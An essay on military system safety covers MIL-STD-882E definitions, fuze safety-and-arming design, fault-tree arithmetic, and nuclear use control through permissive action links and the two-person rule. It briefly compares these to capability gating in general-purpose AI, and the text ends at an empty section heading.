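# Military system safety for munitions and other inherently dangerous systems, and what it offers AI

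## Accidents and intended effects in systems built to destroy

System safety is a branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine could accidentally kill people or damage property, and removes them or makes them less likely before anyone uses the machine. The United States armed forces have applied it to their equipment under a common standard, MIL-STD-882, since 1969. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), with one change from 2023. Munitions, such as bombs, shells, missiles and mines, are hard to fit into this approach because, unlike trucks or radar sets, they harm people when they work as intended. Engineers who make safety claims about a munition must therefore first specify which harm they mean.

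An aircraft bomb may kill people with the same blast in four different situations, but only the first is plainly a safety failure in the classical sense. In the first, the bomb explodes while a ground crew is loading it. In the second, a thief takes it from a depot and sets it off in a city. This is a matter of use control, the measures that stop unauthorised people from using a weapon. In the third, a pilot drops it on a lawful military target and destroys the target. That is what the bomb is for, and commanders and lawyers answer for whether it should happen. In the fourth, a pilot drops it and every part works, but it destroys a building that planners had mistaken for an enemy headquarters. Whether this is a safety failure is contested, because nobody wanted those deaths but the weapon worked as designed.

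### The parts of a munition and the stages of its life

Most of a bomb's weight is its steel case and its main charge, a high explosive that tolerates ordinary handling and detonates only under a violent shock. The fuze, the part of a munition that keeps it safe, arms it and sets it off, supplies that shock. It contains a small amount of far more sensitive explosive and a device that determines when it fires, such as an impact switch or a timer. A safety and arming device, inside the fuze or next to it, interrupts the path between the two explosives. In many designs, a metal barrier blocks the path or a rotor holds the detonator out of line, so that the main charge does not detonate if the detonator fires early. Arming takes the munition from a state in which it cannot function to one in which it can, and a well-designed device completes that change only after the munition has left its launcher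 or aircraft.

That moment comes very late in a bomb's life, if it comes at all. Workers fill the case at a plant. The bomb then travels by road, rail or ship to a depot, where it may lie for years, and later to an airfield or aircraft carrier, where crews fit the fuze and hang the bomb under a wing. It may fly and come back unused. If no one ever drops it, workers at a disposal site still have to take it apart. The Department of Defense counts all of this as the life-cycle, from design through production, inventory and operation to disposal. It also requires engineers to assess each hazard in every "mode", meaning a condition such as storage, transport, maintenance or demilitarization.

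Before a bomb is released, any explosion is wrong, whoever is nearby, so safety engineers have an unusually clear task for almost the whole life of the weapon. After release, the task is less clear because whether an explosion is wrong depends on what the bomb is falling towards, and a simple fuze cannot distinguish a headquarters from a hospital.

### The definitions of hazard, mishap, risk and safety

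The Department of Defense made its definitions of these four words mandatory for everyone who works under MIL-STD-882E. Slightly shortened, they are:

| Term | Meaning in MIL-STD-882E | Reference to plan or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition, real or only potential, that could lead to a mishap | The event must be "unplanned" |
| Mishap | An event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or environmental damage; also "negative environmental impacts from planned events" | The harm must be "unintentional", except harm to the environment |
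| Risk | The severity of a mishap combined with its probability | None of its own; it depends on "mishap" |
| Safety | Freedom from conditions that can cause the harms in this list | None |

Without the word "unintentional" in the definition of a mishap, a bomb that killed one enemy soldier would have caused a "catastrophic" mishap, the most severe category, since a single death is enough to qualify. The standard's preferred remedy for a hazard is to eliminate it by design, which for a bomb would mean leaving out the explosive. "Unintentional" comes directly before "death", but it must also apply to the rest of the list, or every enemy vehicle the bomb destroyed would count as a loss of equipment.

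The word "unintentional" is also fairly recent. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) and *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) both defined a mishap as an "unplanned event" that resulted in one of the listed harms. The 2012 definition instead applies "unintentional" to the harm. This matters for a strike that goes exactly to plan and kills a family whom no one knew to be in the building. It is not a mishap under the older wording but appears to be one under the 2012 wording, because nobody intended those deaths. Yet the 2012 definition of hazard still refers to an unplanned event and gives "mishap" as another name for it, which suggests that the strike would not count.

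Rodriguez (2012) explained in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation to a defence engineering conference, that the drafters added "unplanned" to the definition of hazard to stress that mishaps are typically not planned. She did not explain why they switched to "unintentional" in the definition of mishap. They probably did not mean to bring targeting decisions into system safety by changing one adjective.

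She did give a reason for the environmental exception, which was to let environmental specialists use the standard's method of assessing risk. These specialists deal largely with harm from equipment that works properly. The Department of Defense expects a contractor's environmental hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E to consider noise from operating the system, pollutant emissions, and hazardous substances that escape during routine maintenance and use. A howitzer on a practice range can therefore fire perfectly all year and still produce mishaps in this sense, through noise and residues in the soil. The exception does not cover people whom the gunners aim at and kill in war.

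So the Department already applies its risk method to some foreseeable harm from correct operation. This is a weak precedent for anything wider, because the exception served the needs of one professional group and established no general principle about foreseen harm. Other military rules even take the opposite approach. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), the loss of a drone is not a reportable mishap if a commander deliberately sent it into danger because operational needs outweighed the risk of losing it. Accepting the risk in advance is enough to keep the loss out of the mishap reports, even though the commander did not want to lose the drone. The safety office must still tell the Air Force's chief of safety who accepted the risk.

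The definition of safety does not mention plans or intentions, and its wording has barely changed since 1977. Read literally, it rules out a safe bomb, because a case full of high explosive is a condition that can cause death at every stage from the filling plant onward. In practice, engineers aim for acceptable risk, which is risk that the responsible authority will accept without further measures. The definition of system safety explicitly sets that aim within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. A bomb that could never explode would meet the definition of safety but not the aim of system safety, because it would be ineffective.

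A more workable reading comes from an example in the 1977 edition, where the Department of Defense noted that fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, "whereas the fuel itself is not". By the same reasoning, the explosive in a bomb is not a hazard, but explosive that a stray electrical current could set off on the loading cart is part of one. The department lost this distinction in 2000, when it defined a hazard as any condition that can cause injury or damage, with no reference to a mishap. That definition covered the explosive in every bomb. In 2012 the department added the word "unplanned", which more or less restored the earlier idea that the hazard lies in where and when the energy could escape.

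### How investigators sort the four outcomes

The rules for investigations show how the armed forces divide the four outcomes in practice. They are more concrete than the definitions in a design standard, which do not specify who takes charge after an explosion.

A bomb that explodes on its cart during loading is easy to classify as an accident. The Department of the Air Force lists the inadvertent actuation, release or launch of an explosive device as an explosives mishap, and it can count an event as one even if nothing explodes, provided that explosives were present. In engineering terms, the bomb has malfunctioned by performing its main function at the wrong time. Contractors look for such malfunctions in the functional hazard analysis, one of the analyses in MIL-STD-882E, by asking what follows if each function of a system is lost or degraded, or happens "out of time or out of sequence".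 The Department of Defense's description of this analysis equates hazards with "functional failure or malfunction". This is narrower than the department's general definition, because a toxic propellant can injure a worker without any function failing.

When a thief uses a stolen bomb to kill, the thief intends the deaths but the bomb's owner does not, and the definition of mishap does not specify whose intention counts. The investigation rules deal with such cases by putting criminal investigators in charge. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) requires safety investigators who discover that criminal conduct helped to cause a mishap to suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators. The authority that convened the safety investigation then decides whether it will continue. The rule still uses the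 word "mishap" for such an event, so it can remain a safety matter even when a crime helped to cause it.

For nuclear weapons, the Department of the Air Force instead groups "accidental, unauthorized, or unexplained events" in a single category of nuclear accident, presumably because the consequences are so grave that the motive matters less at first. Accidents and deliberate acts still require different engineering because a thief, unlike lightning, will look for a way around a safeguard. A switch that withstands every plausible accident may give little protection against a person with tools and time.

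The Department of Defense officially classifies friendly fire as a mishap, even when the weapon works as designed. It requires a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent a recurrence, and a separate legal investigation, which collects evidence for litigation and discipline. No one may serve on both for the same event. Safety investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, because getting frank accounts matters more to their work than punishing someone.

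Civilian deaths in a mistaken strike are harder to classify. The general definition of mishap in the investigation rules, which the Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) reproduces, includes injury to people outside the Department "caused by DoD activities", but it again requires an unplanned event. A practice bomb that lands off the range and hits a farmhouse meets that requirement, but a bomb that hits a farmhouse the pilot aimed at because of bad intelligence may not.

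Such a strike can still reasonably be treated as a safety matter, because crews identify targets through displays, sensors and software, and MIL-STD-882E already requires hazard identification to cover human interfaces and intended use. But choosing a target is a command decision, which a safety engineer has neither the authority nor the information to review. The 2023 change added a definition of civilian harm to the standard, but *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists no amendment to the definition of mishap.

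A weapon's intended effect is the harm that its users mean it to do to a target when they use it lawfully. None of the 49 terms defined in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E covers this idea, although "unintentional" makes no sense without it. The closest thing to a working test is in the Air Force's rules on its own property. When a missile destroys a target drone in an authorised trial, the Department of the Air Force waives the mishap report if the extent of the damage was expected or desired and the damage happened at the planned time and for the anticipated reasons. These conditions are useful because an investigator can check them against a written test plan. They do not establish that anyone should have fired the missile, a judgement that commanders make in war under the law that binds them.

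### The same difficulty in general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer does not specify in advance. Suppose someone asks such a model to find a weakness in a piece of software, and it correctly describes one. The software's owner could use the answer to repair it, and an intruder could use the same answer to break in. The model has performed equally well in both cases, so an analysis that looks for malfunctions would find nothing to report. Even the wider definition of hazard in MIL-STD-882E fits badly, because it concerns unplanned events and the intruder planned this one. The model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability to give serious help with grave harm, and this is often the same ability that makes it useful. Capability gating means making such a capability available only to certain users or under certain conditions,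 for example to security staff whose identity the developer has checked. Weapons engineers have worked for about eighty years on devices that are dangerous when they work as intended. It is an open question how much of their practice applies to a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot know in advance who will use it to cause harm or what they will target.

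## How fuzes keep a munition unarmed until it is clear of its user

A gun crew stands a few metres from the shell it fires and would be killed if the shell exploded in the first hundredth of a second. The fuze has to prevent that and still let the shell explode several kilometres away. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), most fuzes of the First World War relied on a single safety mechanism. They were typically "in line", with no barrier between the sensitive explosive and the main charge, and warheads were prone to explode unintentionally. Redington, a US Army fuze engineer, wrote that most fuze safety requirements have been "paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians". In the Second World War, designers began to require that a fuze sense two independent environments before it arms, meaning physical conditions that act on the munition, such as acceleration, spin or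 the pressure of air rushing past.

The US Navy issued its fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, in June 1967, and the Army's munitions command issued a separate one in May 1969. The Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1971), dated September 1970, replaced both. Four more editions came before the current one, Revision F, the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017). A one-page notice, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023), validated Revision F without changing it. In *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) listed Revision F as the published edition in August 2026 and reported that work on Revision G had started. They named drones and machine learning among the developments affecting fuze standards. MIL-STD-1316 does not apply to hand grenades or nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have their own devices,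 such as the strong link, a switch that opens only to a unique signal.

*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes the two-environment rule as the Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, California, had practised it for thirty years. A fuze needs at least two independent safety features, meaning that one can fail or be defeated without affecting the others. Different environments must release these features, and at least one feature must respond to something the fuze senses after the munition has begun to move.

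### An artillery shell from the rack to safe separation

In storage, two locks hold a typical shell's rotor in place, keeping the detonator out of line. The first, a setback lock, is a weight on a spring. When the gun fires, the shell accelerates forward at thousands of times the acceleration of gravity. The weight lags behind, an effect called setback, and compresses its spring, which frees the rotor on one side. The second lock is a pin that a spring presses inward. Grooves in the barrel make the shell spin, and the spin throws the pin outward.

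Once both locks are out, the spin turns the rotor. An escapement, the toothed part that makes a clock tick, slows the turn, so the detonator comes into line only after the shell has left the barrel and flown some distance. The shell is then armed, and impact can set it off.

If a soldier drops the same shell from a truck, the jolt may shift the weight for a moment, but the shell does not spin, so the second lock stays in. A shell that rolls down a slope spins a little but undergoes no setback. Setback and spin need to be independent only in accidents, since firing the gun produces both. It is hard to think of an accident that would accelerate a shell as violently as firing does and also spin it.

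The distance the shell must fly before it arms depends on safe separation, the distance from the launcher at which an explosion no longer endangers the user. According to Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, the board defines this as the distance at which the crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has an even chance of breaking bare skin. It depends on how the case breaks up, not on the fuze. Designers normally delay arming until the munition has passed that distance, but Fowler noted that they sometimes have to compromise. If the target can shoot back, a missile that arms too late may be more dangerous to its user than one that arms slightly too early.

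### Why a launch command is not an environment

Fuze engineers distinguish environments from events. An event is something that happens in the munition or its launcher, such as a launch command, fins unfolding, or the disconnection of the umbilical, the cable that joins a missile to its launcher. Events normally accompany a launch, but they can happen without one. A mechanic can unplug the cable in a hangar, and a short circuit can put the voltage that stands for "launch" on a wire. Fowler's example was the thermal battery, which powers a missile in flight and is known to ignite by accident. If the battery's output released a safety feature, the missile could lose that safeguard while still on its rack.

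*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) presented fuze designers with a scheme in which the fuze receives a launch command, the cable disconnects one second later, and the missile's guidance computer then confirms that its sensor has measured ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds. The quiz offered several sound reasons for rejecting this as an arming environment. The command and the disconnection are events, and the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. The last objection is perhaps the easiest to miss, because acceleration is a good arming environment. But the fuze receives only a computer's report of it, and a faulty computer could send the same report on the ground.

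The rule has exceptions. According to Fowler, a launch command can count as an environment if it irreversibly commits the munition to complete the launch. Where a second environment is very hard to sense, Janow allowed the fuze to use an event instead, provided that it accepts the event only under some further condition, such as within a set time window. Both exceptions raise the question of whether the signal can occur without a launch, and capability gating in AI models raises a similar question about whatever signal unlocks the capability.

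Janow ruled that velocity and acceleration do not count as different environments. Velocity is acceleration added up over time, so anything that pushes a munition hard enough for long enough produces both. For the same reason, his board would not accept two setback locks as two independent features. The exception is a multistage rocket, where each stage produces its own pattern of acceleration and the fuze can require a gap between them.

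Some weapons give a fuze very little to sense. A bomb falls from its aircraft without a violent push or a spin, and Fowler observed that bomb fuzes therefore tend to be much more complex than missile fuzes. He also warned against moving a proven fuze to a new weapon without checking that the weapon produces the conditions the fuze senses. For example, a device that arms on launch acceleration is useless in a munition that never accelerates at more than 1 g.

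### Energy from the launch itself

A fuze also needs energy to move its rotor or charge its firing circuit. If that energy comes from the launch, it is absent while the munition is in a depot, so no fault there can release it. A compressed spring or a battery, by contrast, holds energy for the munition's whole life. Fowler described a missile fuze that avoids storing this energy before launch. After launch, a probe swings out into the air stream, and air pressure drives a piston that compresses the arming spring. At the end of its stroke, the piston releases the second lock on the rotor. The spring does not hold enough energy to arm the fuze until the missile is flying fast.

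Revision F gives preference to launch energy but does not require it. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) explains that designers may use stored energy only if their analysis shows that no failure of the energy source would make the fuze exceed its permitted failure rates. Where practical, the same stored source should not both remove a lock and arm the device.

The Army board made one such concession for shells that burst in the air at a chosen point, often after flying over friendly troops. The designers wanted the shell to stay unarmed until just before it burst, to protect the troops below, but by then the launch energy was gone. They used a small explosive-driven piston to push the barrier into the armed position, breaking a metal tab on the way. Janow acknowledged that without a spin lock this design departed from the standard in two ways, because it used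 stored energy and because the tab was only a block, not a lock. The board accepted it after rigorous tests of the tab with the setback lock missing, and on evidence that pistons of this type do not fire without the right signals. An accident would still have to defeat two safeguards. Janow then asked the fuze engineers in his audience whether there was a better way.

### The permitted failure rates

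*MIL-STD-1316E*, the 1998 edition, set limits for each phase, and Redington gave the same figures in 2024:

| Phase | Arming too early | Functioning too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

"Functioning" means the fuze sets off its explosive. A fuze that arms early has failed even if nothing explodes. Under Revision F, as Lalbahadur quoted it, a fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the barrier's position would let the explosion through only 0.5 per cent of the time. The limits on arming loosen after launch, presumably because the dangerous period then lasts only a fraction of a second and an armed fuze still needs something to set it off. Inside the tube, the limits on arming and functioning are consistent if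 no more than one in a hundred fuzes that arm there go on to explode.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing. The Navy's Mark Series of safety and arming devices, which arm on launch acceleration, had the best record Fowler could cite, with more than 175,000 in service since 1957 and no safety failures. Even if every device had gone through a full trial, that record would fit a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 58,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, while one in a thousand takes only about three thousand. This is a practical reason for requiring two safety features, because engineers can test each to a rate they can observe and then multiply the two rates.

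### Working a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and branches down to the faults that could produce it. Where several faults must all happen, they meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply. Where any one fault is enough, they meet at an OR gate, and the exact formula for two faults with probabilities A and B is A + B − (A × B). Many engineers only add the probabilities, which is harmless when they are small. Redington used coin flips to show that adding fails when they are large. By addition, two people who each flip a coin have a 100 per cent chance of getting at least one head, and three people have 150 per cent.

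For a shell that arms before launch, the top gate of the fault tree is an AND gate, because both locks must fail. Each lock has an OR gate under it. Suppose the first lock fails if its spring breaks or a worker leaves out a part, each with a probability of 0.0005. The lock fails about once in 1,000 times. If the second lock is equally good, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000, which just meets the limit.

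Fowler stressed that engineers may multiply in this way only if the two features are independent, and that total independence is impossible. Two locks in the same housing, for example, both depend on that housing. In his electrical example, a fuze treats one voltage as the signal for "launch" and another as the signal for "first manoeuvre". A single stray 28-volt current could satisfy both, even though the signals seem unrelated. Revision F calls this a common-cause failure, the failure of two or more safeguards through one shared cause.

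A small shared cause does a surprising amount of damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 per cent of each lock's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other lock. The shared cause then occurs with a probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The remaining failures are independent and coincide with a probability of 0.00099 × 0.00099, or about 0.00000098. Together they come to about 0.000011, or 1 in 90,000, which is eleven times the permitted rate. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below:

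| Illustrative design | Chance that every lock fails |
|---|---|
| Two locks at 1 in 1,000, no shared cause | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two locks at 1 in 1,000, 0.1 per cent of failures shared | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Two locks at 1 in 1,000, 1 per cent shared | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Three locks at 1 in 1,000, 1 per cent shared by all three | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Two locks at 1 in 10,000, 1 per cent shared | About 1 in 990,000 |

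Adding a third lock barely helps if it has the same weakness as the first two. Designers would do better to find and remove the shared cause, which is why reviewers spend so much effort checking whether two signals are really different. Redington wrote that the main purpose of a fault tree is to show that no single fault can defeat the design, and he distrusted any analysis that relied on probabilities below one in a trillion. When he wrote, official guidance on drawing these trees was scattered across several documents. In 2026, Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed a joint procedure as still in preparation.

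A fault tree also contains only the faults someone has thought of. Fowler recalled a technician who accidentally hardened a launch latch during heat treatment and did not report it. The latch developed fine cracks that were hard to see and later broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed everything the standard test procedures required.

### Software that counts as certain to fail

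Software is hard to represent in a fault tree because its failures are not random. Engineers can estimate how often a spring will break from other springs, but a programming error is either there or not, and it will produce the same fault every time the same conditions arise. Redington reported that the Army's board therefore tells analysts to enter software and microprocessor logic with a failure probability of around 100 per cent. This deliberately pessimistic figure saves them from working through an extremely complicated set of paths to defend a smaller one.

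Analysts can then "prune" the branch if an AND gate joins it to something reliable enough. Suppose software controls when the detonator triggers, and a mechanical safety device with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 blocks the explosion. If the software always triggers too early, the chance of an explosion before launch is 1 × 0.000001. This meets the limit, so that part of the analysis no longer depends on the details of the code.

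But if the software also releases one of the two mechanical locks, that lock counts as open, only the other remains, and the chance of early arming rises to 1 in 1,000. At an OR gate, the software would make failure certain regardless of the rest of the tree. The designers must then take the software out of that role or add protection that does not depend on it. Where software controls a safety feature, *MIL-STD-1316E* required detailed analysis and testing of the code, and Revision F keeps that approach.

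Pruning is valid only if the software cannot affect the safeguard on the other side of the gate. Revision F therefore requires designers to isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other functions. If they cannot, Janow explained, any shared component, including its software, counts as part of the fuze and must meet the whole standard. A guidance computer that signaled to the fuze when both environments had occurred would need a safety failure rate of one in a million, which Fowler thought too expensive in most cases.

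### Electronic fuzes without a barrier

Many modern fuzes have no rotor or other barrier. They contain only explosives that tolerate ordinary shocks, which are set off by a thin foil that bursts when a large, sudden current passes through it. The fuze is safe as long as its firing capacitor, which stores the charge for that current, is empty. Regulators took a long time to accept this design. The Navy's 1967 standard banned electric initiators without a barrier behind them, and the 1977 edition still stated that the basic safety requirements for such systems had not been established. The 1984 edition set out requirements, including that no electrical signal below 500 volts may fire the initiator. Janow believed that 500 was the lowest figure everyone in the room could agree on, and he saw no compelling reason to change it.

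Revision F requires at least three switches between the power supply and the firing capacitor. Lalbahadur's *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* also included this requirement in a preview of the new edition. At least one switch must be static and one dynamic. A static switch only has to close to pass energy, and one of its most common failures is sticking closed. A dynamic switch must keep opening and closing to pass energy, so it passes none if it sticks in either position. In Fowler's arming sequence for such a fuze, launch closes the first static switch and a second environmental condition closes the other. After the safe-separation delay, the dynamic switch starts running and charges the capacitor.

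A runaway circuit could in principle imitate that running signal. Janow therefore barred any clock from the device if its frequency might drive the dynamic switch by accident. He also barred designers from using one signal to close more than one static switch. At least two separate logic devices must control the switches. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) explained how the Navy and the other services wanted engineers to choose them. Each should be the simplest device that can do the job, and nobody should be able to reprogram it. If logic devices control every safety feature, at least two features must use different kinds of logic device, so that one manufacturing flaw or one burst of radiation is less likely to defeat both. The manufacturer must disclose every function on the chip, including those the fuze does not use. Designers should apply power as late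 as they can, since this type of fuze cannot arm without it.

### Duds as the cost of fuze safety

Every lock that can stop a fuze from arming too early can also stop it from arming at all. If each lock opens correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, a fuze with two locks arms 99.8 per cent of the time and one with three locks 99.7 per cent. Designers also design fuzes to stay unarmed if they break. Fowler put the usual reliability target at 99.5 per cent, after what may be twenty years or more in service, and wrote that making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable. If an army fired a million shells with fuzes that just met that target, it could leave 5,000 unexploded on the ground, while the safety limit would allow one of the million to arm before launch.

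Fowler reserved the word "dud" for a munition or part that received all the right conditions and still failed. When a fuze correctly senses that the launch was wrong and stays safe, the munition is a dud but the fuze is not. The distinction makes sense for an engineer deciding whether the fuze needs fixing, but a farmer who later finds the shell in a field can't tell whether its fuze failed or worked correctly.

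A mechanical fuze can stop after it has armed, and it may then stay armed indefinitely. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* claims that electronic fuzes present no unexploded-ordnance problem, because they are as safe without power as on the day they left the factory. The company makes such fuzes, and its claim is too strong. Draining the fuze's firing capacitor removes the most likely way for a dud to go off, but the high explosive remains, and someone still has to clear it. The 1998 edition of the standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allowed 30 minutes for the firing energy to drain after the fuze's arming life ended or the fuze failed. Revision F changed this limit to as short a time as is practical. Both editions call for features that help disposal teams.

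The permitted failure rates do not cover unexploded ordnance. They apply only from manufacture until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection, so a shell that kills a civilian ten years later does not count against the one-in-a-million limit. According to Redington, a separate system safety board deals with unexploded ordnance in the Army.

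## Locks, codes and the two-person rule on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have separate safeguards against deliberate misuse because a thief can open one lock and then start on the next. Multiplying the failure rates of two locks, as fuze engineers do, therefore gives no useful estimate of how well a weapon would resist a thief. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) requires use control to allow authorised use and to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. An unauthorised user may be a thief, an officer acting without orders, or an ally who decides alone to use an American weapon. Delay is useful because it gives troops time to recover a stolen weapon.

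Unlike a safeguard against accidents, a safeguard against people needs a secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the signal that opens the strong link, which guards against accidents, is unclassified. It only has to be a pattern that no accident is likely to produce. A code that keeps out a thief must be secret, so somebody has to decide who may know it. Most disputes over nuclear locks have been about that decision.

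The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires the staff who design and build American warheads to reassess use control periodically against new threats. They must also guard against parts that a hostile supplier has tampered with. The department counts "denial of authorized use" as a failure, as well as unauthorised use, because an enemy who could jam every lock could stop the United States from using its nuclear weapons.

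### American bombs on allied aircraft

During the 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war, but American law required it to keep possession of them. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and found allied aircraft on runways with American bombs aboard. In some places the only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine.

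At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the United States had technical custody of the nuclear weapons it had sent to its allies but "very little real custody". The committee worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about local officers seizing the weapons, which Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for such locks were under way.

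Kennedy gave the order on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It committed the government to buying "permissive links", later called permissive action links or PALs, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in the hands of American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a technical review a week earlier. Wiesner distinguished four things a lock might be for, each harder to achieve than the one before:

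| Possible aim of a lock | Wiesner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Stop one mentally ill person from using a weapon | Existing safeguards already did this in part; locks would add "probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside his review |
| Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or battle | The available locks would "certainly deter" it |
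| Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force | Not fully possible until weapons could destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock |

He offered five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert, and engineers could finish it by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered American weapons in Europe and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. Even this programme included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for front-line troops. Its size and forward position made it hard to fit with a lock, and presumably made it one of the easier weapons to steal.

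Wiesner also noted that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked. If circumstances demanded, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today" even with a working lock on the weapon.

The locks were not installed on the Jupiters in time for the Cuban missile crisis that October. According to the History News Network, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American custodians to "destroy or make inoperable" the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's authorisation. Control still depended on whether a few soldiers were willing and able to disable a missile in front of their allies.

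Installation of PALs elsewhere was slow. Bellovin noted that in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL when the host country's army and air force reportedly faced off over them. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed in 1962 as a stopgap for bombs that engineers could not easily convert.

### Several codes, few guesses

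The early locks did little more than stay shut until someone entered the right number. Bellovin described later types that respond to several codes. One code may unlock a particular group of weapons, so that commanders can release some and keep the rest locked. Other codes let crews test the lock, change its code or lock the weapon again. Some types permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong entries.

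Limiting the number of tries makes a code much harder to guess. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock has a million possible codes and a thief can try one every five seconds. He could try them all in about two months. If the weapon disables itself after ten wrong codes, his chance of success is 1 in 100,000, however long he has. This assumes that he is guessing, and the limit does not protect against someone who has the code.

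Disabling the weapon also stops a thief from making repeated attempts, as he could on an ordinary safe, because only a weapons plant can repair the weapon. The owner loses the use of it too. That is acceptable if the weapon has been stolen but a serious problem if a crew has mistyped its code under fire, so designers have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

### The two-person rule

Codes offer little protection against people who are supposed to have access, so the armed forces rely on the two-person rule, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls the most important part of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who does not understand the work cannot serve as the second person.

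Both people must also have passed a screening programme, which includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a personnel file check and an interview. Supervisors keep reassessing them afterwards. The screening matters because two people are not independent in the way that two fuze locks can be. They may be friends, equally tired, or afraid of the same commander. Screening cannot remove these shared causes of failure, but it makes it less likely that both people are dangerous.

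The Department of Defense's directive on nuclear weapons surety adds a further separation by keeping the people who know most about a weapon's weaknesses off any two-person team that could reach it. The rule applies to anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers sensitive information about how someone might deliberately misuse a nuclear weapon.

During maintenance, the two-person rule has workers watch each other but does not physically stop either from acting alone. At launch, the rule can make the action itself require two people. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both at once. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) found that almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some version of the rule. In some, two people each enter part of a code. In others, a second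 official must be present to verify the order, or separate chains of command control the missiles and the warheads.

### Who may order a launch and who can carry it out

Lewis and Tertrais distinguished authority, the legal right to order the use of nuclear weapons, from ability, the physical power to use them. A president has the authority but cannot fire a missile from the White House, and relies on a missile crew that has the ability to fire one but no right to decide to. The two-person rule divides ability so that no single crew member can act on a private decision, but it does not divide authority.

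In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), the president proves his or her identity to the Pentagon's command centre with codes from a card. The centre then sends the order directly to the launch crews, with an unlock code for the missiles. These checks establish that the order came from the president or a lawful successor, but nobody in the chain is responsible for judging whether it is sane.

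*The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) argued that the system exists to make sure that the president, and nobody else, can use the weapons, and that people who look for a check on the president have misunderstood it. Wellerstein traced the arrangement to the 1940s, when President Truman insisted that an elected civilian, not a general, should make this decision. The need for speed became a justification later. In a discussion that the National Security Archive quotes, President Kennedy said that logic gave "no reason" for the president to have the decision, but that history had given it to him.

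Wellerstein recounted that in 1973 Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", and was dismissed for asking. If crews began to judge orders for themselves, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate.

Crews could still refuse a launch order, and Lewis and Tertrais reported that at least one submarine captain had said he would demand confirmation and a reason for such an order in peacetime. Lewis and Tertrais thought it unwise to rely on such refusals, especially in a crisis, when even an irrational order might seem plausible. They proposed that Congress require the president to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs where time allows, without giving any of them a veto. They found no evidence that adversaries take a country's nuclear threats less seriously because its leaders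 decide collectively. This weakens the usual argument for leaving the decision to one person, at least outside a surprise attack.

### The always/never dilemma

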